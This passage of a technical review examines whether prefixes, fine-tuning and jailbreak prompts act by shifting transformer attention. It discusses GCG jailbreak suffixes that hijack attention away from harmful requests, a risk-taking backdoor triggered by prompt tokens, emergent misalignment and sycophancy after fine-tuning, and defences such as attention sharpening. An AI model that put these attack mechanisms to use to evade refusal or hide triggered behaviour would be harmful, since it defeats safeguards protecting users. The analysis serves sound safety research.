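Wang and colleagues treated these scores as a close approximation of changes in the attention pattern, because prefix tuning modifies nothing outside attention. But a prefix can change a head's output a great deal without changing the text's relative weights, as in the three-token example. Aleksandrov and colleagues give another reason for caution. In Gemma, an unoptimized padding prompt of the same length also shifted the activations substantially, and it made the model's answers worse. The algebra and the attention maps make it very likely that prefixes change attention patterns in deep models, but no one has measured how much, or whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

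Wang and colleagues attribute the poor performance to a trade-off inside the softmax. A prefix that takes a large share of the attention leaves little for the text, while one that takes a small share has little effect. The share also depends on the length of the text. In the three-token example, a prefix with score 2 gets 40% of the weight. With a hundred times as much text and the same mix of scores, it gets 0.7%. Raising the prefix's score by 4.6 would restore the 40%, but the same prefix would then get 98.5% of the weight when used with the original three tokens.

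To avoid this competition, they moved the learned part out of the softmax. Their method keeps the head's ordinary output and adds $\phi(q_i)M$, where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function of the query and $M$ is a trained matrix. They compared accuracy after training on a single example per category.

| Task | Llama: prefix | Llama: LoRA | Llama: new method | Qwen: prefix | Qwen: LoRA | Qwen: new method |
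|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions | 5.6% | 36.2% | 45.2% | 21.2% | 26.8% | 37.3% |
| 14 topics | 61.3% | 90.1% | 92.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% | 96.9% |
| Questions about dates | 21.3% | 67.4% | 71.2% | 52.0% | 61.4% | 76.6% |

The improvement is consistent with the trade-off but doesn't establish it, because the new method makes two changes. It removes the competition for attention and replaces a short list of vectors with a more flexible matrix, and either change could have helped. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not thoroughly tested the parts of the design separately. Prefixes can still work in recent models. On the comment-labelling task, Aleksandrov and colleagues used 100-token prefixes to raise the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.466 to 0.836 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 0.631 to 0.821 in gpt-oss-20b. They did not compare the prefixes with LoRA.

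### Ordinary prompts and worked examples

Instructions and worked examples at the start of a prompt act like a prefix. A model that reads from left to right computes their keys and values before it reaches the question, so these can't depend on the question. Li and colleagues show that a learned prefix with the same keys and values would give identical answers if both methods number the question's positions the same way. In the first layer, worked examples therefore don't change how attention is divided among the question's own words, as long as the model encodes only the distances between words. In higher layers the division can change, because the question's words already contain information from the examples.

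Petrov and colleagues extend the comparison by predicting that worked examples will probably not teach a model to translate into a language it has never seen. They also infer that successful adversarial prompts bring out abilities that safety training had only masked. Both claims are plausible extensions of their experiments, but neither follows from a theorem about one layer.

When the added tokens are a document, they no longer add one nearly constant vector to the head's output. The output is still a mix of what the head would copy from the question and what it would copy from the document, but the document's part depends strongly on the query. A head can put nearly all its weight on the sentence that contains the answer, as an induction head finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies "Sally". Where the model looks within the document then determines the answer, even if the relative weights among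 the question's words don't change.

Written instructions and learned prefixes can also improve the same task in different ways. Aleksandrov and colleagues compared their prefixes with GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a plain-language instruction. Most of GEPA's gain disappeared when they stopped requiring the labels in a set order, so the rewritten instruction had mainly improved Gemma's formatting. The gain from the learned prefixes remained, which means they had improved the choice of labels.

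The comparison between a learned prefix and real words doesn't hold at all in encoders, which read in both directions. Real words at the start can take in information from later words and pass it on, but a learned prefix can't, because the model discards its outputs after each layer and inserts new trained vectors. *All You Need is One* (2025) found that in the T5-Base encoder, these vectors attended mostly to one another and very little to the input.

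The position of text also matters in left-to-right models, because text after a request can attend to the request. The keys and values of that text in deeper layers therefore depend on the request, so no fixed set of trained keys and values could replace them. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether text after the request, such as an adversarial suffix, can do more than a prefix.

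## Does fine-tuning change where a model looks or what it writes?

Unlike a learned prefix, fine-tuning can change how a head compares two words of a text, because it may alter the query and key matrices. To find out whether a new behaviour depends on such changes, we have to distinguish the matrices that training may alter from those it alters most and those whose changes the behaviour depends on. Even if training changes the query matrices, the behaviour may not depend on the new attention patterns. Training can also redirect attention in later layers without changing those matrices.

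### How an edit reaches attention in later layers

Changing a layer's value matrices, output matrices or MLP does not change that layer's attention patterns, but it can change those of later layers, because their heads compute queries and keys from what the layer writes.

The algebra is simplest for a rank-1 change, which adds the product of two vectors to a matrix, $\Delta W = a^\top b$. If this matrix writes to the residual stream and its input at position $j$ is $m_j$, the change adds

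$$m_j\,\Delta W = (m_j a^\top)\,b = c_j\,b$$

The direction $b$ is the same everywhere, but the amount $c_j$ depends on the token. Write $H$ for $W_QW_K^\top$, as before, and leave out normalization and the scaling factor. A head in the next layer then computes the score

$$(x_i+c_i b)\,H\,(x_j+c_j b)^\top = x_iHx_j^\top + c_i\,bHx_j^\top + c_j\,x_iHb^\top + c_ic_j\,bHb^\top$$

Adding a steering vector at every position is the special case where $c_j$ is constant, so the last two terms cancel in the softmax. When $c_j$ varies, those terms increase attention to some tokens relative to others.

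For the head with scores 2, 1 and 0, suppose the change adds 2 to the score of any token where $c_j$ is 1. If $c_j$ is 1 at all three tokens, the attention pattern stays the same. If it is 1 at the third token and 0 at the others, the third token's weight rises from 0.09 to 0.42, even though the head's own matrices have not changed.

### Knowledge edits that attract attention

Knowledge editing produces almost exactly this situation. The ROME method makes a rank-1 change to one MLP matrix so that, for example, a model completes "Eiffel Tower is located in" with "New York". The change is designed to have a large effect at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" and as little effect as possible elsewhere.

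*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested the side effects in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on 1,683 facts. The table shows how often the model ranked the desired answer above the competing one. The last column shows the results with an added penalty on changes in attention, explained below.

| Test | Unedited | ROME | ROME with penalty |
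|---|---|---|---|
| The new fact | 20.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| The new fact, reworded | 17.7% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| The location of another subject, such as the Louvre | 82.4% | 80.3% | 80.9% |
| The same, after a sentence stating the new fact | 62.0% | 30.4% | 49.4% |
| Another property of the Eiffel Tower, such as its colour | 79.7% | 11.9% | 27.8% |

When the prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower, the edited model tended to answer "New York" whatever the question was. The edit did little harm on other prompts.

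The wrong answer became more probable the more the last token's attention pattern had changed (correlations of 0.49 and 0.62 in the last two tests). Attention to the edited subject's last token predicted the error better than attention to other tokens did. To test whether the change in attention caused the error, the researchers put the unedited model's attention weights back into ten neighbouring layers of the edited model. In one test, the probability of the correct answer rose by 29% and that of the wrong answer fell by 54%. In the other, the correct answer became more than eight times as probable and the probability of the wrong answer fell by 90%.

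Much of the damage therefore depended on changes in attention patterns, even though the edit changed only an MLP. Learning the new fact seems to depend on them much less. A penalty can discourage any head from attending to the edited subject more strongly than the strongest head in its layer did before the edit. With this penalty, the model still learned almost every new fact, with smaller side effects. Penalizing changes in all heads worked less well, so some of the changes may be harmless or useful.

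### Which matrices change most

Ordinary fine-tuning is far less selective than a knowledge edit. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares base models with the versions their developers trained to follow instructions. Of the 339 weight tensors (matrices and vectors) in Qwen2.5-7B, all but two small bias vectors changed, and in Llama 3.1 8B every tensor changed. The average change was small relative to the original weights, ranging from 0.6% in Mistral v0.3 to between 11% and 16% in the Llama 3.2 models.

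These averages cover whole blocks, so they don't show whether query matrices changed more than value matrices. Even a comparison by size wouldn't show which changes matter. A small change to a query matrix can change where a head attends if its two highest scores are nearly equal, and a large change can have no effect on the attention pattern if it shifts every score by the same amount.

*Theoretical Insights into Fine-Tuning Attention Mechanism* (Yao, Qian and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect value matrices to learn first. The key matrix's gradient contains the query matrix as a factor, and the query matrix's gradient contains the key matrix. If both matrices start close to zero, both gradients are small. The value matrix's gradient instead contains the attention weights, which sum to 1 from the start. However, a pretrained model's query and key matrices are already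 far from zero, so the argument applies only loosely to fine-tuning.

The relative learning speeds of the QK and OV circuits can affect whether training mainly changes where a model looks or what it writes. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026), models whose QK circuits learned faster than their OV circuits developed sharper attention patterns, even when they performed about as well as other models. The theory covers a single attention layer, but experiments with deeper transformers gave similar results. Two models with the same task score may therefore have changed their attention to different degrees.

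*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) directly measures how fine-tuning changes where a model looks. It compares each head's attention pattern before and after training at every reading position, using the KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions), and averages the results over many texts. Like any comparison of attention maps, this method can't show whether the model depends on the change.

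### Training some matrices and freezing the rest

LoRA makes it easy to choose which matrices to train. Yao and colleagues used it to compare training the query, key and value matrices, alone and in combination, while freezing the other weights of the pretrained model. The table gives accuracy with rank-8 adapters. In MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it must decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question.

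| Task and model | Query | Key | Value | Query and key | Query and value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, Llama 3.1 8B | 80.2% | 66.0% | 86.2% | 81.4% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| QQP, Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% | 84.5% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| MNLI, RoBERTa-base | 74.9% | 73.3% | 80.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| QNLI, RoBERTa-base | 85.7% | 84.1% | 87.5% | 86.6% | 88.9% | 89.5% |

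Training the value matrices alone usually did better than training the query and key matrices together, but the advantage varied by task, and there was none on QQP in Llama. Training the query matrices alone also improved performance substantially, so neither kind of change was essential for these tasks.

The comparison also depends on the learning rate. Yao and colleagues got their best results when the value matrices learned faster than the others. They explain this with a simplified model, $f(x) = x(W^* + a^\top b)$, where $a$ stands for the query and key matrices and $b$ for the value matrix. One training step changes the output by a term proportional to $\eta_a\lVert x\rVert^2 b^2$ and another proportional to $\eta_b(xa^\top)^2$, where $\eta_a$ and $\eta_b$ are the learning rates. Because $\lVert x\rVert^2$ grows with the width of the model, $\eta_a$ has to shrink as the width grows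 for both parts to keep learning at a useful speed. The simplified model has no softmax, and the right ratio between the learning rates varies in practice. When they trained the full query and value matrices of RoBERTa on MNLI with a ratio of 4, accuracy fell to 35.4%, which is close to guessing.

Leaving queries and keys unchanged may also help a model keep its ability to learn from examples in its prompt. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that training only the value matrix can preserve this ability while achieving competitive results on a new task. The paper's theory is about linear attention, which omits the softmax.

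Adapters outside attention can do better still. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many researchers followed it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) compared attention adapters with MLP adapters in Llama 3.1 8B and in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates only some of its MLPs for each token. The attention adapters learned clearly less well. The number of parameters doesn't explain the gap, because in Llama a rank-256 attention adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than a rank-128 MLP adapter with 240 million. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no gain. These results held in both supervised training and reinforcement learning on maths problems, and the researchers tried a range of learning rates for each set-up.

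Thinking Machines suggests that early in training, the layers with the most parameters tend to have the most influence on how the model learns. Most parameters are in the MLPs, so this explanation has little to do with attention. The comparison also groups each layer's query and key matrices with its value and output matrices.

When a model learns a task well with its query and key matrices frozen, changes to those matrices were unnecessary in that training run. Changed attention patterns may still have been necessary, as they were for the side effects of ROME. The result also doesn't show how the model would learn if all its matrices were trainable. A model that learns through its MLPs when only they are trainable may rely on its query matrices when those are trainable too. To find out which changes a model relies on after all its matrices have been trained, one has to undo those changes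 selectively.

### Comparing circuits before and after training

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. The prompts described seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and ended with a phrase such as "Box F contains the". Two of the versions were fine-tuned only on arithmetic but also became better at this task.

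In Llama-7B, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads that performed the task as well as the whole model. They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, replacing the output of each remaining head with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | The 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
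| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The original circuit still accounted for at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy. The arithmetic models had larger circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original circuit. The added heads performed the same functions as the original ones.

The circuit works mostly with positions. Some heads find where in the text the right box appeared, others bring this position to the last token, and a final group uses that position to attend to the object and copy it. To see which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues replaced head outputs in Llama-7B with those from the fine-tuned models on the same prompt. Replacing the final group's outputs raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models.

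This patch doesn't separate attention patterns from values, because a head's output depends on both. The fine-tuned heads may have attended more reliably to the right object, or they may have copied a clearer version of it. Another patch, which replaced the outputs of the heads that deliver the position, is more informative. It also improved accuracy substantially. Those outputs enter the queries of the final group, whose weights were still Llama-7B's own, so the improvement probably came in part from the final group attending to the right place more often. Freezing that group's attention patterns during the patch would test this.

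Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for heads that become active when a model learns to reason at length. They used the attribution method described earlier to find a circuit in each model, and called a head emergent if it was in the trained model's circuit but not the original's. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, supervised training on written-out reasoning added many emergent heads, about half of them in the first 100 steps, and most persisted. Reinforcement learning with GRPO added fewer, and their number rose and fell with the reward.

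To check whether the heads mattered, the researchers switched off 5 to 10 of them in two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For comparison, they also switched off heads that appeared only in the original model's circuit. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on four sets of maths and science questions.

| Model and heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
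| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B, original heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, emergent heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B, original heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

Switching off the emergent heads raised three of the four scores in the 7B model, although Park and colleagues write that it consistently made the models worse. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is one problem. In the 1.5B model, the original heads mattered more than the emergent ones on GPQA and AMC.

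The comparison also used different text for each model. The circuit for the original model came from answers in its own style, and the circuit for the reasoning model came from text beginning with phrases like "Okay, so I have this problem", so some heads may count as emergent because the text differs. A head may also become more important because it receives new inputs from earlier layers, even if its own weights hardly change. Switching a head off removes both its attention pattern and its values, so this test can't separate their effects.

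### Fine-tuning that acts like a constant vector

Some fine-tuning may amount to little more than steering. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that draw unstated conclusions from their training data. A model trained to pick the riskier of two options, with neither option labeled as risky, may later describe itself as a risk-taker. Other models learned the distances from an anonymous "City 12345" to known cities and could then name the city.

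The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B with LoRA on the MLPs only, and training a single layer was often enough. They recorded what the adapter added to the model's activations at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For the risk, city and function-learning tasks, nearly all of these additions lay along one line. Using that direction as a steering vector reproduced some of the learned behaviour, although less reliably. Steering vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed the LoRA adapters on these tasks.

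In the notation above, the adapter had learned to add $c_j b$. The amount $c_j$ could vary between tokens, and the similarity measure ignored its sign, so the effect on later attention scores may not cancel. The experiment also couldn't show whether fine-tuning tends to change queries and keys, because only the MLPs had adapters.

Wang, Engels and colleagues tested attention in one task, a backdoor that makes the model choose risky options only when a trigger is in the prompt. Adding a constant vector at the last token produced this conditional behaviour almost perfectly on new examples of the training task. The vector is the same with and without the trigger, so something else in the model must respond to the trigger. They suggest that the vector changes the last token's queries so that they match the trigger's keys. When they restored the original queries at the last token in every layer,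 the backdoor stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary and don't report the same test for the other tasks.

Very small adapters can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, and Anna Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful data converge on similar directions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-1 experiment with risky financial advice in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and reproduced the misalignment. Training on 40 examples of good advice seemed at first to reverse it permanently. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and once they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model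 again. Turner's group had also reported that the adapter's direction turns abruptly during training, but Rao, Gong and colleagues found that this turn did not consistently accompany misalignment.

These findings show how small the learned change can be, but not how it reaches the output. A rank-1 change can act on values, MLPs or later attention patterns. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studies three adapters trained separately on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by inserting the fine-tuned outputs of individual heads into the base model. As in the box task, such a patch transfers the combined effect of attention patterns and values.

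Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, asked instead at which tokens the fine-tuned behaviour arises. They fine-tuned three models with LoRA on 12 tasks and exchanged the stored keys and values between each fine-tuned model and its base model:

- Response habits, such as always answering in German, mostly carried over to a base model that read the fine-tuned model's stored keys and values. They mostly disappeared from a fine-tuned model that read the base model's.
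- Misalignment and sycophancy (agreeing with the user's false claims) also carried over to a large extent. With the full cache, including the answer so far, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time after medical training, compared with 7.2% for the fine-tuned model and none for the base model alone.
- Skills such as extracting records in a fixed format mostly stayed with the fine-tuned weights.

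Much of the effect came from a few tokens that were identical in every training example, such as the markers around the user's message. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning may work like a learned steering vector written into these tokens. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the fine-tuned models seemed to rely less on the stored keys and values. The method can't separate changes in where the model looks from changes in what it writes, because it swaps keys and values together while the receiving model computes its own queries.

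### Swapping attention patterns between two versions of a model

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) provides the most direct test. It examines why models abandon a correct answer to a multiple-choice question when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B have public versions from before and after their final stage of reinforcement learning, and this stage made hints more persuasive in both models.

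The researchers ran each version with the attention patterns that the other version produced on the same prompt. They did this in six middle layers only, and every other computation used the version's own weights. If $S$ is how much a hint raises the probability of the wrong option it points to, the swap moves the fraction

$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{other}} - S_{\text{own}}}$$

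of the difference between the two versions. On new questions, $M$ was between 0.61 and 0.73 in both models and in both directions. Giving the earlier version the later patterns made it more suggestible, and giving the later version the earlier patterns made it less so. Answers to questions without a hint stayed correct.

One control failed at first. The researchers had decided in advance that the six layers should have more than twice the effect of any random set. In Tulu, some random sets had effects of 0.63 to 0.74, and all of these included layer 17, which contains a head that strongly affects the final answer. The researchers then excluded such layers and tried 20 new random sets in each model, all of which had effects below 0.3. Since they noticed the role of layer 17 only after seeing the results, the first failure still weakens the claim that the six layers are special.

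They also swapped queries, keys and values one at a time. In OLMo, swapping queries alone moved 54–57% of the difference. In Tulu, queries moved the most, but keys and values moved nearly as much, with all three between 33% and 50%. So the difference in these layers came mainly through attention patterns, though in Tulu the values also contributed.

Fine-tuning can change a head's queries by changing its query matrix or the inputs to that matrix. In an earlier comparison of base models with their fully trained versions, Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights into the trained model's heads most involved in following hints. The trained model still followed hints almost as often as before. Copying early layers from a fine-tuned model into the base model did change its behaviour, so the method can detect an effect. The difference between the models therefore doesn't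 seem to lie in those heads' own query and output weights, though it could lie in other heads or layers.

An earlier stage of training looks more like steering. Fine-tuning the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 general examples of an assistant at work, none with hints, made it follow hints in chat format as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Adding a single direction at the last token of the prompt had the same effect. On 120 questions, the steered model followed 87% of hints, against 78% for the fully fine-tuned version, but it answered far fewer questions correctly without a hint (40% against 79%). This doesn't conflict with the result of the swap, because a vector added at the last token changes that token's queries and so may direct existing attention heads to the hint. The researchers did not freeze the attention patterns in this test, so the vector may also have acted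 through the MLPs.

No published experiment appears to swap all the query and key weights between a base model and its fine-tuned version. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) offers a suitable method, which inserts fine-tuned weights into a model for chosen components and token positions, and uses it to find which weights are enough to reproduce newly learned facts. Inserting only the fine-tuned query and key weights into the base model would show whether they are enough to produce a behaviour, and restoring the base model's query and key weights in the fine-tuned model would show whether the behaviour depends on the fine-tuned ones. The second test would not undo any changes in attention caused by retrained MLPs and value matrices, so it would have to be combined with frozen attention patterns.

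## Do jailbreak prompts work by moving attention?

A jailbreak prompt changes a model's input, not its weights. Each token added to a harmful request has its own keys and values, so both the attention patterns and the values change.

A steering vector can act directly on values and MLPs, but text added to the prompt can affect the start of the answer only through attention heads. A jailbreak may succeed because those heads attend less to the harmful request, because they copy something from the added text that counteracts refusal, or for both reasons.

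### What a suffix can change

Much of the research concerns suffixes, strings of tokens that an attacker puts after the request. They usually look like gibberish, and most come from GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an automated search method that Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023.

Because tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens, a suffix can't change the request's keys and values in any layer. It can influence only what comes after it, which is the template tokens (the fixed markers that close the user's message and open the model's reply) and the answer.

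In the first layer, a suffix affects the template tokens much as a learned prefix affects the text after it. If the suffix receives a share $\lambda$ of a head's attention, it scales the old output by $1-\lambda$ and adds $\lambda$ times the weighted average of what its tokens supply. This ignores the slightly greater distance between the request and the template tokens. Suppose the head normally writes 10 units in the direction of refusal. If the suffix's weighted average in that direction is 0, it must receive 70% of the attention to reduce the output to 3. If the average is −10, it must receive only 35%.

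In later layers, the suffix can also change how the template tokens divide their attention within the request.

As with a prefix, freezing the original attention pattern would remove the suffix. A random suffix of the same length is a better baseline because the two patterns then line up token for token.

### Heads that turn from the request to the suffix

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that, in each of 13 chat models, one direction in the residual stream controls refusal. To see how a jailbreak affects this direction, they gave Qwen 1.8B Chat 128 harmful requests, each on its own, with an adversarial suffix, and, as a baseline, with a random suffix of the same length.

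At the last template token, the refusal direction was strong for the plain requests and for those with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it was about as weak as for harmless requests.

The eight heads that wrote most strongly in this direction wrote much less of it when the prompt included the adversarial suffix. They also attended less to the request and more to the suffix than they did with random suffixes.

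The two changes are consistent with each other, but the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. The heads' output could also have fallen because of what they copied from the suffix tokens. Arditi and colleagues tested only one suffix in one small model, and they say their analysis doesn't fully explain how suffixes work.

### Attention slipping

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, looked for the same shift in four larger models, across all heads. They added up the attention that the last input token gives to the harmful request when the model is about to begin its answer. Their *attention rate* for a head is this total with the jailbreak text divided by the total without it:

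$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\text{weight on the request with the jailbreak text}}{\text{weight on the request alone}}$$

GCG optimized 60-token suffixes for 100 harmful requests. In Gemma 2 9B, the median attention rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. It also fell markedly in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

Any added text dilutes attention to the request, which may explain why the rate was already below 1 at the start. But the suffix had 60 tokens at both the start and the end, so its length can't explain the later fall. The suffix must have gained attention because of which tokens it contained.

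The first layer shows roughly how large this change is. There, the attention rate is $1-\lambda$, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.3 means that the suffix's share of attention rises from 20% to 70%. With the same number of suffix tokens, this requires their exponentiated scores to grow about ninefold relative to those of all the other tokens.

Hu and colleagues also studied AutoDAN, which rewrites the text around a request, and many-shot jailbreaking, which puts invented conversations before it. They replaced random parts of the jailbreak text with the placeholder "x" and measured the attention rate as they varied how much of the original text they kept. When they kept more, the attack succeeded more often and the request received less attention.

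This comparison is weaker than the one with suffixes. A string of placeholders carries almost no information, so a model might attend to it less than to any meaningful text, harmful or not. Ordinary text of the same length would have been a better control.

The attention rate has other limits. It treats a drop in a head's weight on the request from 0.01 to 0.003 the same as a drop from 0.6 to 0.18, although the first head probably contributed little before or after the drop. It also ignores the value vectors. Most importantly, the evidence is correlational. Attention to the request fell as attacks became more successful, but the researchers did not restore that attention while keeping everything else fixed.

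Two existing defences gave similar correlations. Token Highlighter shrinks the input vectors of tokens that seem important to an attack, and SmoothLLM combines a model's answers to several randomly altered copies of the prompt. Stronger settings of either defence reduced attack success and raised the attention rate. However, both defences damage the jailbreak text, and that damage could be what stops the attack, with the change in attention as a side effect.

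### Two explanations for one defence

Hu and colleagues then proposed *attention sharpening*, a defence that acts directly on attention patterns. It divides the scores of the prompt's tokens by a temperature $T$ below 1 before the softmax, and keeps the prompt's total weight the same. Each token's new weight is proportional to $A_j^{1/T}$, so large weights grow and small ones shrink.

The researchers give two reasons why sharpening might help. It may concentrate attention on the harmful request, so that the model recognises it and refuses, or on the jailbreak text, so that the model attends too little to the request to answer it.

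These explanations predict opposite changes in attention to the request, and both changes are possible. With $T = 0.5$, sharpening squares each weight and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a head puts 0.3 on one request token and 0.7 on one suffix token, the request's share falls to 0.16. If the 0.7 is spread evenly over seven suffix tokens, the request's share rises to 0.56.

The table shows averages for the four models. The researchers tested the defences on prompts that had succeeded without any defence. The win rate is the share of answers to ordinary requests that GPT-4 preferred to an older OpenAI model's answers.

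| Defence | Attack success rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% |
| Attention sharpening | 51% | 80.7% |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% |

With sharpening, attack success ranged from 28% in Gemma to 75% in Mistral. The defence also worked fairly well when the researchers ran GCG against the sharpened models. Average attack success was 42% without sharpening and 23% at the lowest temperature, but low temperatures also made ordinary answers worse.

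These results show that changing attention patterns can stop some jailbreaks. They don't show that the change works by reversing attention slipping, because the attack success rate would fall whether the model refused the request or overlooked it. Measuring the attention rate with sharpening applied, and counting refusals separately from irrelevant answers, would distinguish the two explanations.

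### Blocking and restoring the suffix's influence

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) ran causal tests, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They took 1,000 successful GCG prompts and used attention knockout to block one later part of the text at a time from attending to the suffix. Blocking the template tokens made almost every attack fail, while blocking other parts, such as the opening words of the answer, only occasionally made one fail.

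Some of this follows from how the model works. The suffix can't change the request's keys and values, so template tokens that can't attend to the suffix compute almost the same thing as they would without it. We would therefore expect the answer to begin with a refusal.

The follow-up tests are more informative because they changed how the answer began. Blocking the same path still stopped almost all the attacks when the answer began with filler tokens or a word of agreement. When it began with a whole phrase of agreement, the block stopped over 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. The template tokens therefore pass on more from the suffix than what makes the model open with a cooperative word.

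The researchers also tested whether this path was enough to make the model comply. They made 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same request, but the model refused one and answered the other. The researchers copied the attention layers' outputs at the template tokens from the run where the model answered into the run where it refused. In most cases the model then complied, although its prompt still contained the unsuccessful suffix.

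Neither test separates patterns from values, because knockout removes the effects of both and the patch transfers the effects of both.

### Measuring how much the suffix contributes

To measure the suffix's influence, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a *dominance score*. Write $A^h_j$ for the weight that head $h$ at the last template token puts on token $j$, and $v^h_j$ for what that token supplies to the head. The contribution of a group of tokens $S$ in one layer, and the layer's whole attention output, are

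$$y_S = \sum_{j\in S}\sum_h A^h_j\, v^h_j, \qquad y = \sum_{j}\sum_h A^h_j\, v^h_j$$

The dominance of $S$ is the part of its contribution that points in the direction of the whole output, relative to the size of that output:

$$D_S = \frac{y_S \cdot y}{\lVert y\rVert^2}$$

The scores of all the tokens sum to 1. Since the measure multiplies weights by values, it can't separate the two routes by itself.

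For example, suppose a head gives a request and a suffix equal weight, and each supplies a value of 2. The suffix's dominance is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 if the suffix's weight increases to 0.75 and the values stay the same, or if the weights stay equal and the suffix supplies 6.

In one comparison, the request's contribution to the attention output began to fade after about layer 7, and a successful GCG suffix dominated the output after about layer 15. Neither happened when a row of exclamation marks replaced the suffix. In the upper half of the network, GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as any other kind of suffix the researchers tried, including random words, irrelevant facts and formatting instructions. They call this dominance *hijacking*.

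It was strongest for suffixes that worked on many requests. The researchers defined a suffix's *universality* as the share of 741 harmful requests on which it succeeded. The GCG search had used only one request to find each suffix, but most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the full set, and the best worked on 20–60%. Among 350 suffixes, universality had a rank correlation of 0.55 with average dominance in layer 20. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the correlation was 0.62 in layer 21. Dominance in the first and last layers showed no such correlation.

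The relationship persisted among prompts that the model had refused, so dominance isn't just a sign of compliance. A correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The most universal suffixes all had very high dominance, which suggests that hijacking is necessary for high universality but may not be sufficient.

One variant of the measure uses only the highest 1% of attention weights from the suffix to the last template token, without the values. It also rose with universality, which is the paper's clearest evidence that attention patterns differ between weak and strong suffixes. But the suffixes' values could also differ, and the correlation doesn't show which difference makes the stronger suffixes succeed.

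### Suppressing the largest contributions

Ben-Tov and colleagues turned the finding into a defence that doesn't require knowing where the suffix is, or whether there is one. It selects the 1% of contributions from the user's text to the template tokens that have the highest attention weights, and multiplies those contributions by 0.1.

They tested it on 1,500 prompts per model, chosen so that 60% of the attacks succeeded without the defence. AlpacaEval measures the quality of ordinary answers, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

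| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

A small fraction of the contributions was therefore necessary for most of these attacks. The researchers note that shrinking a contribution is equivalent to lowering its attention weight after the softmax. But it is also equivalent to shrinking the value that the head reads, so the defence doesn't show that abnormal attention weights caused the attacks to succeed.

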